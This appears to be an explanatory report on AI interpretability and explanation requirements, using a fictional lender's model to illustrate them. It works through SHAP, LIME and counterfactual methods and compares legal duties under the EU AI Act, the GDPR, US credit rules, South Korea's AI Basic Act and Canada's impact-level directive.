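# Interpretability requirements in AI development and organisational governance

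## What does it mean to require interpretability?

An interpretability requirement is a rule that people must be able to understand an AI system's behaviour, or get reasons for it, before an organisation deploys the system and while it remains in use. Laws and regulators impose some of these rules, and organisations set others for themselves. They matter most where a model shapes decisions about people, as in credit, insurance, medicine or public benefits, and where the model is too complicated for anyone to follow its calculations from input to output.

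When a lender refuses a loan because a model predicts too high a risk of default, the applicant wants to know why and what would have changed the decision. The validator, who checks the model but did not build it, needs to know how it treats applicants in general, including whether the relationships it has learned make sense and where they stop holding. The manager, who answers for the model's use, has to understand its consequences and limits well enough to challenge the people who built it. In most of the guidance for banks reviewed in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), internal audit has a narrower role and only checks whether the bank's rules for managing models work in practice.

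There may also be a loan officer who can overrule the model. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes one who used to go through credit scores, income statements and employment history in a set order. The officer now also gets a recommendation with a list of risk factors, and has to decide whether to follow, modify or override it.

A printout of the model's equations would help the validator but not the applicant. A workable rule is therefore an explanation requirement: a written, checkable statement of what the organisation must explain, to whom, when and how accurately.

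### Two words that trade places

The field's two main terms are interpretability and explainability, and official documents differ on which is which. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute (the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors), use interpretability for the inner workings of a model and how it arrived at an output, and explainability for the output itself and why the model produced it. Ramachandram and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Toronto, draw the same distinction.

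The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses this distinction. In its voluntary risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), explainability refers to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), and interpretability refers to what an output means given the system's purpose (the "why"). NIST is revising the framework, so this may change. The international standards bodies' technical specification on this subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and avoids the problem by putting everything under the heading of explainability.

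The clash matters in practice because a bank that writes "the model must be interpretable" into a contract may want to look inside the model, but a supplier using NIST's definitions could meet the wording by describing what the outputs mean.

From here on, *interpretability* means the degree to which a person can understand how a model works inside. *Explainability* means the degree to which a person can get the reasons for a model's output, even if they can't understand how it works inside.

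Interpretability and explainability are both matters of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to settle for "yes, to a certain extent", with the threshold depending on the context and on who is asking. This makes "the model shall be explainable" a poor requirement, because nobody can establish whether a model meets it. Someone can check a more modest and specific requirement, such as "every refusal letter names the two inputs that raised the predicted risk most, and a validator who recomputes them gets the same two".

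### Readable models and explained ones

One way to meet an interpretability requirement is to use an interpretable-by-design model, whose structure a person can read. In a decision tree, the reader follows if-then branches to the prediction. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve, and the prediction comes from adding one number from each curve.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, so even a decision tree is unreadable in practice if it has thousands of branches. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification contains a similar caution about models with millions of parameters. In that draft, ISO/IEC also distinguishes an opaque box, which has no intelligible structure, from a closed box, which gives outsiders only its outputs. A short scorecard that a vendor keeps secret is closed but not opaque, and a better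 contract would give the customer access to it. A large neural network with published weights is still opaque, even though anyone can inspect the weights.

The other way is a post hoc explanation, which someone produces by applying a second method to an opaque model after training. An explanation's *fidelity* is how closely it matches what the model computes, and post hoc methods do not guarantee high fidelity.

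Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs, and the people who want one are mostly validators, developers and regulators. A local explanation covers one output, such as one refusal. The same method can serve both purposes, since averaging the size of each input's contribution over thousands of local explanations gives a rough global ranking of the inputs.

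### Dividing up a refusal with Shapley values

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It produces feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP and feature importance are the methods that UK financial firms use most, according to a survey by UK regulators that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite. SHAP's mathematics comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to split a team's winnings when each player's worth depends on who else is playing.

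Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from three inputs: debt ratio (D), missed payments (M) and income (I). The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The model predicts 30% for one applicant.

The calculation starts by pretending to know less. With none of the applicant's inputs known, the prediction is 10%, the average over the lender's other applicants. With some inputs known, the method fills in the missing ones with other applicants' values, runs the model many times and averages the results. For this applicant the predictions, in percent, are:

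| Known inputs | none | D | M | I | D, M | D, I | M, I | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 10 | 16 | 20 | 12 | 27 | 17 | 22 | 30 |

So there are 20 points to account for, from 10 to 30. The number due to the missed payments depends on the order in which we consider the facts. If we consider the missed payments first, they move the prediction from 10 to 20, which is 10 points. If we consider them last, they move it from 17 to 30, which is 13. Shapley's solution is to average their contribution over every possible order.

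| Order in which inputs become known | D adds | M adds | I adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, I | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| D, I, M | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| M, D, I | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| M, I, D | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| I, D, M | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| I, M, D | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 6.67 | 11.17 | 2.17 |

Every row adds up to 20, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. Missed payments account for 56% of the total, debt ratio for 33% and income for 11%. An applicant might well receive the explanation as percentages like these. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a sample sentence for insurance customers in which driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium.

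Three inputs can be ordered in six ways, but ten can be ordered in 3,628,800, so practical software samples the orders or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. If the model simply added up one term per input, all six rows would be identical. They differ because the inputs interact (missed payments count for more once the debt ratio and income are known), and the average hides that. The calculation doesn't use the 20% cut-off, so the attributions explain why this applicant got 30% when the average is 10%, which is slightly different from explaining why the lender said no. They also don't show that a clean payment record would have secured the loan, even though subtracting 11.17 from 30 gives 18.83, which is below the cut-off. The 11.17 is an average over orders, measured against a mix of other applicants rather than a clean record.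 Testing whether a clean record would have changed the decision requires running the model on the changed application.

### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also produces attributions. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, for example with a little more debt or a little less income, and runs the model on each of them. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the real application. The weights in the simple model are the explanation. The method relies on the assumption that even a very complex model is roughly linear across applications similar enough to the real one. Whoever sets up the method decides how much to alter the copies and what counts as close, so two competent analysts can get different weights for the same refusal.

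A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For the fictional lender, that means finding the nearest application whose predicted risk is at or below the 20% cut-off. In one example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have brought a loan offer. They suggest that such a statement may suit lay people better than a technical explanation. Someone first has to decide how to compare a drop in debt with a rise in income, and may have to choose among several small changes that would each have worked. A change that the applicant cannot make is not much use as advice.

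SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations describe the model rather than the borrower. A higher income would have changed the prediction, but none of these methods can show whether it would have made this person more likely to repay.

### What there is to explain at each stage

Part of the reason for the refusal lies outside the model. People chose the 20% cut-off, the old loans the model learned from, and the definition of a default. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue that most explanation methods ignore such decisions. Their Holistic Explainable AI framework, published in August 2025, has six components: data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality, and a communication channel that carries the explanations to users. It comes with a set of 112 questions. The framework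 is useful for identifying what could be explained, but it isn't evidence that the explanations would be true, because it assumes that every method in the workflow is sound and correctly applied.

Their workflow runs from data to monitoring, but an organisation has to manage a longer life cycle that covers purpose, data, training, validation, approval, use and retirement.

At the purpose stage there is no model yet, but developers can already explain what it will predict, how they will measure success, and why they chose that measure. Most of this belongs to the analysis set-up component. In the paper's example, a system for breast cancer data tells its user that the task is to sort patients into those with and without cancer. It also tells the user that it will use the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, because finding the real cases matters. The fictional lender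 would have to give its reasons for the cut-off at this stage. NIST expects a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to build the system at about this point. This is also a sensible time to assign a risk class, a category that reflects the harm the system could do and sets the safeguards it must have.

The data component covers what is in the training records, such as how many defaults they contain, where values are missing, and which groups have few records. The learning process component covers which settings the developers tried and how performance changed during training. Few people have a use for this second component. Paterakis and colleagues cite a study with 36 participants in which only the machine-learning experts benefited from seeing this information.

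*Validation* here means a review of a model's soundness by people who did not build it. The ISO definition that NIST quotes is confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for its intended use. Bank supervisors add that the people doing it must be independent of the developers, and this report follows them. Data scientists also use the word for testing their own models on held-back data. Validators draw on the model output component, mainly for global explanations, and on model quality, which covers where the model makes mistakes and whether it treats groups fairly.

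Approval is the decision about whether the existing explanations are good enough. It produces no new explanation, so it has no component of its own in the framework. An *approval gate* is a point in development that a system may not pass until an authorised person has accepted specified evidence. If a system cannot fully meet a requirement, the approver may instead accept an extra safeguard, called a compensating control. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour some flexibility of this kind for complex models that perform well.

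A *control* is any rule, check or technical measure that an organisation uses to keep a risk within limits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, distinguishes controls from the evidence that they work. Its November 2026 framework for bank examiners puts measures that may prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions under "control", and testing, documentation and audit under "assurance" (OCC, 2026). The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence" and is mainly for generative systems and agents, while ordinary credit-scoring models come under separate OCC principles. An explanation can be a control, as when it helps a loan officer catch a bad refusal, or assurance, as when it is kept in the validator's file.

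Once the system is in use, the requirement shifts to local explanations, one for each applicant who asks. If the *provider*, which developed the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it, are different organisations, the deployer has to answer applicants about a model it did not build. To support this communication channel, Paterakis and colleagues propose a language-model agent that gathers the technical results and words them for each user. Explanations are also worth keeping and comparing over time, because they can reveal *attribution drift*, a change in which inputs drive the outputs. If income slowly overtook missed payments as the main reason for refusals, the lender would want to know why, even if the refusal rate stayed the same.

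The Holistic Explainable AI components also omit retirement, though ISO/IEC lists it as a stage with explainability considerations and NIST asks for procedures to phase systems out safely. An applicant may dispute a refusal after the lender has replaced the model. To respond, the lender needs the old version, the inputs as they were on the day of the decision, and the settings of the explanation method, including the group of other applicants that supplied the 10% starting point.

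## What must organisations be able to explain by law?

The explanation a refused loan applicant can legally demand depends on the country, and the company that must give it may not have built the model. Two laws matter most in the European Union (EU). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions that use personal data. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, regulates AI systems according to their risk. The United States has no general federal law of either kind, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

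Most of the AI Act's explanation duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, access to public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. The fictional lender's model is therefore high-risk, although a model that only detects fraud would not be.

| Legal duty | Who owes it, and to whom | When | What they must explain or record |
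|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider, to authorities | Before release, with updates afterwards | General logic, design choices and the reasons for them |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider, to deployer | In design and on delivery | How to interpret the output, and the system's limits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider and deployer, to the people overseeing the system | In design and during use | Enough to interpret an output and override it |
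| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider builds the logging function | During use | Events that allow others to trace what happened |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider, to authorities | After release | Whether the system still complies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer, to the affected person | After a decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller, to the person whose data it uses | When the person asks | How it used the person's data to reach the result |
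| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor, to applicant | Usually within 30 days of a completed application | The specific main reasons for a refusal |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | AI business operator, with no recipient specified | While offering the system | The result, the main criteria and an overview of the training data, where technically feasible |

### What the provider has to supply

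The provider's first duty under the AI Act is to the authorities. Article 11 requires it to prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July amendments, lists what the documentation must contain, including the general logic of the system, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". This is mostly a global explanation, together with decisions from the purpose stage. The wording does not specify how to describe the relevance of the parameters, so a provider could rank the inputs by average SHAP value or write two paragraphs of prose.

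The duty to the deployer is more demanding. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, known risks, and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups.

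Some of the items most relevant to explanation are conditional. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. It would still have a general duty to make the output interpretable, but it could try to meet that duty with a page explaining what a score of 640 means. A lender buying a scoring system would do better to require the explanations it needs in the contract, because it will have to answer the applicants.

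Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system while it is in use, such as the loan officer who can overrule the recommendation. The provider must deliver the system in a form that allows them to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" that an overseer might take into account, but doesn't name any. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even if the provider supplies a good explanation screen, oversight could still fail because the officer has only four minutes per file or no real power to disagree.

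Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the system operates. For most systems the article does not specify which data the log must contain, and it does not require the reasons for each output. A log with the time, the application number and the score might well satisfy the article, but the lender would need much more to reconstruct an explanation later.

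Retention periods are also a problem. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, but the minimum for logs is six months unless other law sets a different period, as financial-services law may for a bank. If an applicant disputes a refusal after a year, the lender might still be able to describe its model in general but have deleted the logs it needs to explain that decision.

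Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release and check that it continues to comply. Since compliance includes Article 13, a provider could reasonably monitor whether deployers can still interpret the output. But Article 72 does not specifically require it to track explanations, so a provider that monitors only accuracy could miss attribution drift. The Commission was going to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but the July 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

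### The affected person's right under the AI Act

These duties all apply between companies and authorities, or within a company. *Article 86* of the European Commission's consolidated text gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

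The deployer must give this explanation even if it bought the system, and the explanation must cover the decision, not just the model's output. For the fictional lender, it would presumably have to mention the 20% cut-off and what the loan officer did with the recommendation. A list of SHAP values would include neither. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the inputs that moved the model's prediction most, but the phrase could also mean a short account of the steps the lender followed. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues for an explanation that lets consumers challenge the decision effectively. An account of the steps alone would not let them do that.

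Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In consumer lending, one law to check is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers a right to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, under national rules that were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

### Postponed dates and missing standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The postponement covers Articles 11 to 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26.

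Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter, which the legislators did not postpone, so people have formally had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, though, Article 86 applies to almost nothing for now, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. Under Article 111, the Act also binds operators of systems released before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027 only if the design changes significantly after that date. Those systems include every credit model in use today.

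The exemption for older systems may matter more in the long run than the postponement, because it has no end date for private companies, whereas systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that the exemption also covers further units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A lender could put a model into service in November 2027 and keep the exemption for as long as it left the design unchanged. In practice, lenders redevelop their models as borrowers and the economy change, so they should gradually lose the exemption. How fast depends on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design, which the amended text does not settle.

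One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, on quality management.

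That standard is EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC introduced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers how a provider organises its work, and following it gives no presumption that a system's output is interpretable. The standards that might settle that question are still being drafted. In July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed separate drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight. Outsiders have had trouble following the work, and in November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, used *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) to press for more openness.

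Even a finished transparency standard may not specify a numerical level of fidelity, so companies that wait for one before deciding how accurate their explanations should be could wait a long time.

### The GDPR and a ten-euro phone contract

The GDPR already gives people in the EU an enforceable right to an explanation, and a dispute over a mobile phone contract established its scope. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand, and CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

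Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to the claimant, CK. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although it had given CK nothing further. CK went to court again, and in 2022 the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what information the company had to provide.

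In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), the CJEU ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision.

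The Court also said that for a credit profile, for example, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered this as a possibility for the Austrian court to consider, so companies remain free to explain a decision in another way.

Dun & Bradstreet had objected that the information was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Secrecy no longer excuses a company from having an explanation, because the authority may ask to see one. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses what the judgment means for companies that automate decisions.

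The judgment largely settled a debate that began before the GDPR applied. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The only explicit mention was in a recital, which isn't binding, and they took Article 15 to require only a general description of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if people can use it to exercise their rights, which in practice amounts to a right to an explanation. The CJEU's position was much closer to Selbst and Powles's, since it found that the right exists and covers the individual's own result.

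The Court's ruling concerned decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already made it harder for companies to avoid this category by having a person sign off on each score. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, producing a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. CK could therefore demand the explanation from Dun & Bradstreet rather than from the phone operator.

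If a loan officer actually weighs the recommendation against other evidence, the GDPR right to an explanation probably doesn't apply. Article 86 of the AI Act should eventually fill this gap, but it puts the duty to explain on the deployer. In a case like CK's, someone would first have to determine whether the phone operator, which only received a score, had deployed the scoring system.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

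The US duty is narrower and older, with more detailed rules on what the explanation should look like. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

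The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. Of the official texts discussed here, this came closest to explicitly requiring fidelity tests.

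Under the second circular, CFPB (2023), lenders may not choose the closest sample reason from the checklist in Regulation B's model forms if it does not reflect the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable.

The Bureau has withdrawn both circulars. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first among dozens of documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that these included multiple items on AI and credit refusals, which accounts for the second. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, wrote that withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

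Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, which both require them. Applicants can also sue under the Act without the Bureau's help. A lender that stopped checking its reasons in May 2025 would be taking a considerable risk. However, lenders no longer have an official statement of how the rule applies to opaque models, including the footnote about validating approximations.

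The commentary on Regulation B also describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a credit score. Both look for the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. One compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. The other compares them with people who only just passed. Suppose the fictional lender used a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 60, and this applicant scored 45:

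| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 38 | 18 | 24 | 4 |
| Debt | 15 | 25 | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| Income | 10 | 22 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 85 | 40 | 61 | 16 |

If the lender compares this person with all applicants, payment history is the main reason for the refusal and debt comes last, but the order reverses if the comparison is with applicants who barely passed. The commentary allows either method, so two lenders with the same scorecard could lawfully send this person different letters, and both would describe the scorecard correctly. The second comparison is arguably more useful to someone who wants to know why they didn't pass.

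The commentary allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender using a scorecard can check this by calculation. An opaque model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate them, perhaps with SHAP. There is then no true set of points to compare the estimates with. Measuring SHAP values against the average applicant resembles the first method, and changing the comparison group can reorder the reasons, as it does here.

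### South Korea's qualified duty

Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the final result and the main criteria behind it, and for providing an overview of the training data. High-impact uses include loan screening and recruitment. The training data requirement is unusual, because applicants refused a loan or job in the EU or the US ordinarily have no right to information about the data used to train the AI.

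The whole duty to explain under the Korean Act applies only as far as is technically feasible, which is the opposite of the position the CFPB took in 2022. A Korean provider with an opaque model could argue that a full explanation is not feasible and offer a partial one, so providers of less interpretable models might have a lighter duty. The Act's general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation has a similar qualification.

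Enforcement is mild so far. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and it applies to breaches such as ignoring a corrective order, not directly to poor explanations. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. People subject to fully automated decisions may have a better chance of getting an explanation under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which has included a right to request one since March 2024.

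### What remains for the organisation to decide

None of these laws requires a particular explanation method or sets a numerical threshold for fidelity. The two methods in the Regulation B commentary are optional, as is the CJEU's suggestion about varying the person's data. The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate a system's outputs are, but a model can predict defaults very well while the explanations given for its predictions are wrong. Some other rules, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal bodies and the European aviation regulator's guidance, make finer distinctions between explanations. Bank supervisors also have their own expectations for models.

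The CJEU's phrase "actually applied", the AI Act's word "correct" and the commentary's requirement to cite factors actually scored all rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model. An organisation can therefore breach these rules even if every applicant finds its explanation clear and satisfying. The laws don't specify how to establish a mismatch or how much of one a court or regulator would tolerate.

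A lender therefore has to fill in the missing parts itself. For customers in both the EU and the US, its explanation requirement might read as follows:

- Every refusal letter gives up to four reasons, which the lender ranks by comparing the applicant with people who just passed.
- An applicant who asks also learns which realistic change to their data would have altered the result. The lender finds this by rerunning the version of the model that made the prediction.
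- The lender keeps the inputs, the model version and the comparison group for as long as the applicant can bring a claim.
- Each quarter a validator recomputes the reasons for 200 letters. If the first reason differs in more than four of them, the lender stops sending letters until it has found the cause.

No statute sets the limit of four letters in 200, or 2%. The lender chose it and should record why. It might defend the figure by showing that the differences come from near-ties between two reasons, either of which would have been fair to give. Its case would be much weaker if the differences clustered among applicants from one group. The limit only determines when to stop the process, so an applicant who received the wrong reason can still complain about that letter even if the lender stays within the limit.

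## How can explanation levels be tied to risk classes?

An organisation with many AI systems can sort them into risk classes and attach different explanation duties to each class. The fictional lender wrote its explanation requirement only for loan refusals, but it probably has other models, such as one that routes customers' emails. Having a validator recompute 200 explanations a quarter would be excessive for an email router.

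The EU AI Act ties explanation to risk coarsely, through its high-risk class. Canada, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Financial Stability Institute have worked out finer gradings. Canada's rules bind federal departments, EASA's guidance is for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation, and the Financial Stability Institute's paper, by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, is a proposal to bank supervisors.

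### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments have had to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* since 2020. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive would cover a federal department that lends to small businesses, but not a private lender.

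Before deploying such a system, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, names the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have used it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total. The last column below shows how a hypothetical small-business loan system might score.

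| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented loan system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total (raw impact score) | 65 | 169 | 96 |

A system's score as a percentage of the maximum determines its level. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). The loan system scored 96 out of 169 points, or 56.8%, which puts it in Level III.

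There are also 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it can deduct 15% from its raw impact score. Suppose it earns 64 of the 77, or 83%. The deduction lowers its score from 96 to 81.6, which is 48.3% of the maximum, and moves the system to Level II.

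This can happen without any change to the model. Making the model easier to understand, by contrast, would barely affect the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains only one yes-or-no question about this, which asks whether the algorithmic process "will be difficult to interpret or to explain". The other questions about the algorithm cover topics such as trade secrecy, protected characteristics and whether the model keeps learning in use. Even if the department replaced its model with a short scorecard and this removed all ten of its algorithm points, it would still have 86 points, or 50.9%, which rounds to 51% and Level III.

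### What each level requires

The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes include greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The requirements below come from the consultation draft of the amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted directive isn't identical to that draft, since the Secretariat's current guide cites different clause numbers for some of the same duties, so a department should check each duty against the text in force.

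| Requirement (2024 draft) | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | The same, plus individual reasons with each refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | System can decide; people check quality and can override it | As Level I | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
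| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | As Level I | Includes technical aspects, and recurs | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant Deputy Minister | Assistant Deputy Minister | Deputy Head | Treasury Board |

The published account is a global explanation. It covers the system's role in the decision, the input data and their sources, the criteria for evaluating the data, any audit results, and the principal factors behind decisions. The individual reasons are a local explanation, though broader than a list of SHAP values. They must include the principal factors that led to the output and how officers used it. A Deputy Head is the most senior official in a department, and an Assistant Deputy Minister is one rank below. In the 2023 text, systems at Levels I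 and II needed no approval of this kind.

When the loan system drops from Level III to Level II, four duties fall away or become lighter:

- A person no longer has to make the final decision. The system can refuse a business by itself, as long as people check its quality and can override it.
- An Assistant Deputy Minister can approve the system instead of the Deputy Head.
- Staff need only high-level training.
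- The notice telling businesses about the automated system no longer has to direct them to the published explanation.

The department must still give each refused business the reasons for its refusal, with a link to the published explanation. It also needs an expert review, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

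The explanation requirement therefore changes only once, between Level I and Level II. People affected by a system that could cause irreversible harm are entitled to the same kind of explanation as people affected by one with moderate effects. This is defensible if the purpose is to let people contest a refusal, since someone refused a small grant needs to know why just as much as someone refused a large one. But an organisation using a Level I system could refuse someone and just refer them to a web page, unless some other law entitled that person to reasons.

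### Does mitigation change the level?

The deduction seems to conflict with another passage in the assessment guide, where the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes that the required measures are meant to reduce risks, but that "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project".

The two passages are compatible if they refer to different measures. The deduction depends on how the department answers the 41 mitigation questions while working out its level. The passage about implementation refers to the duties in the table above, which follow from the level. A department doesn't move to Level II by having a person make every final decision, because Level III already requires that.

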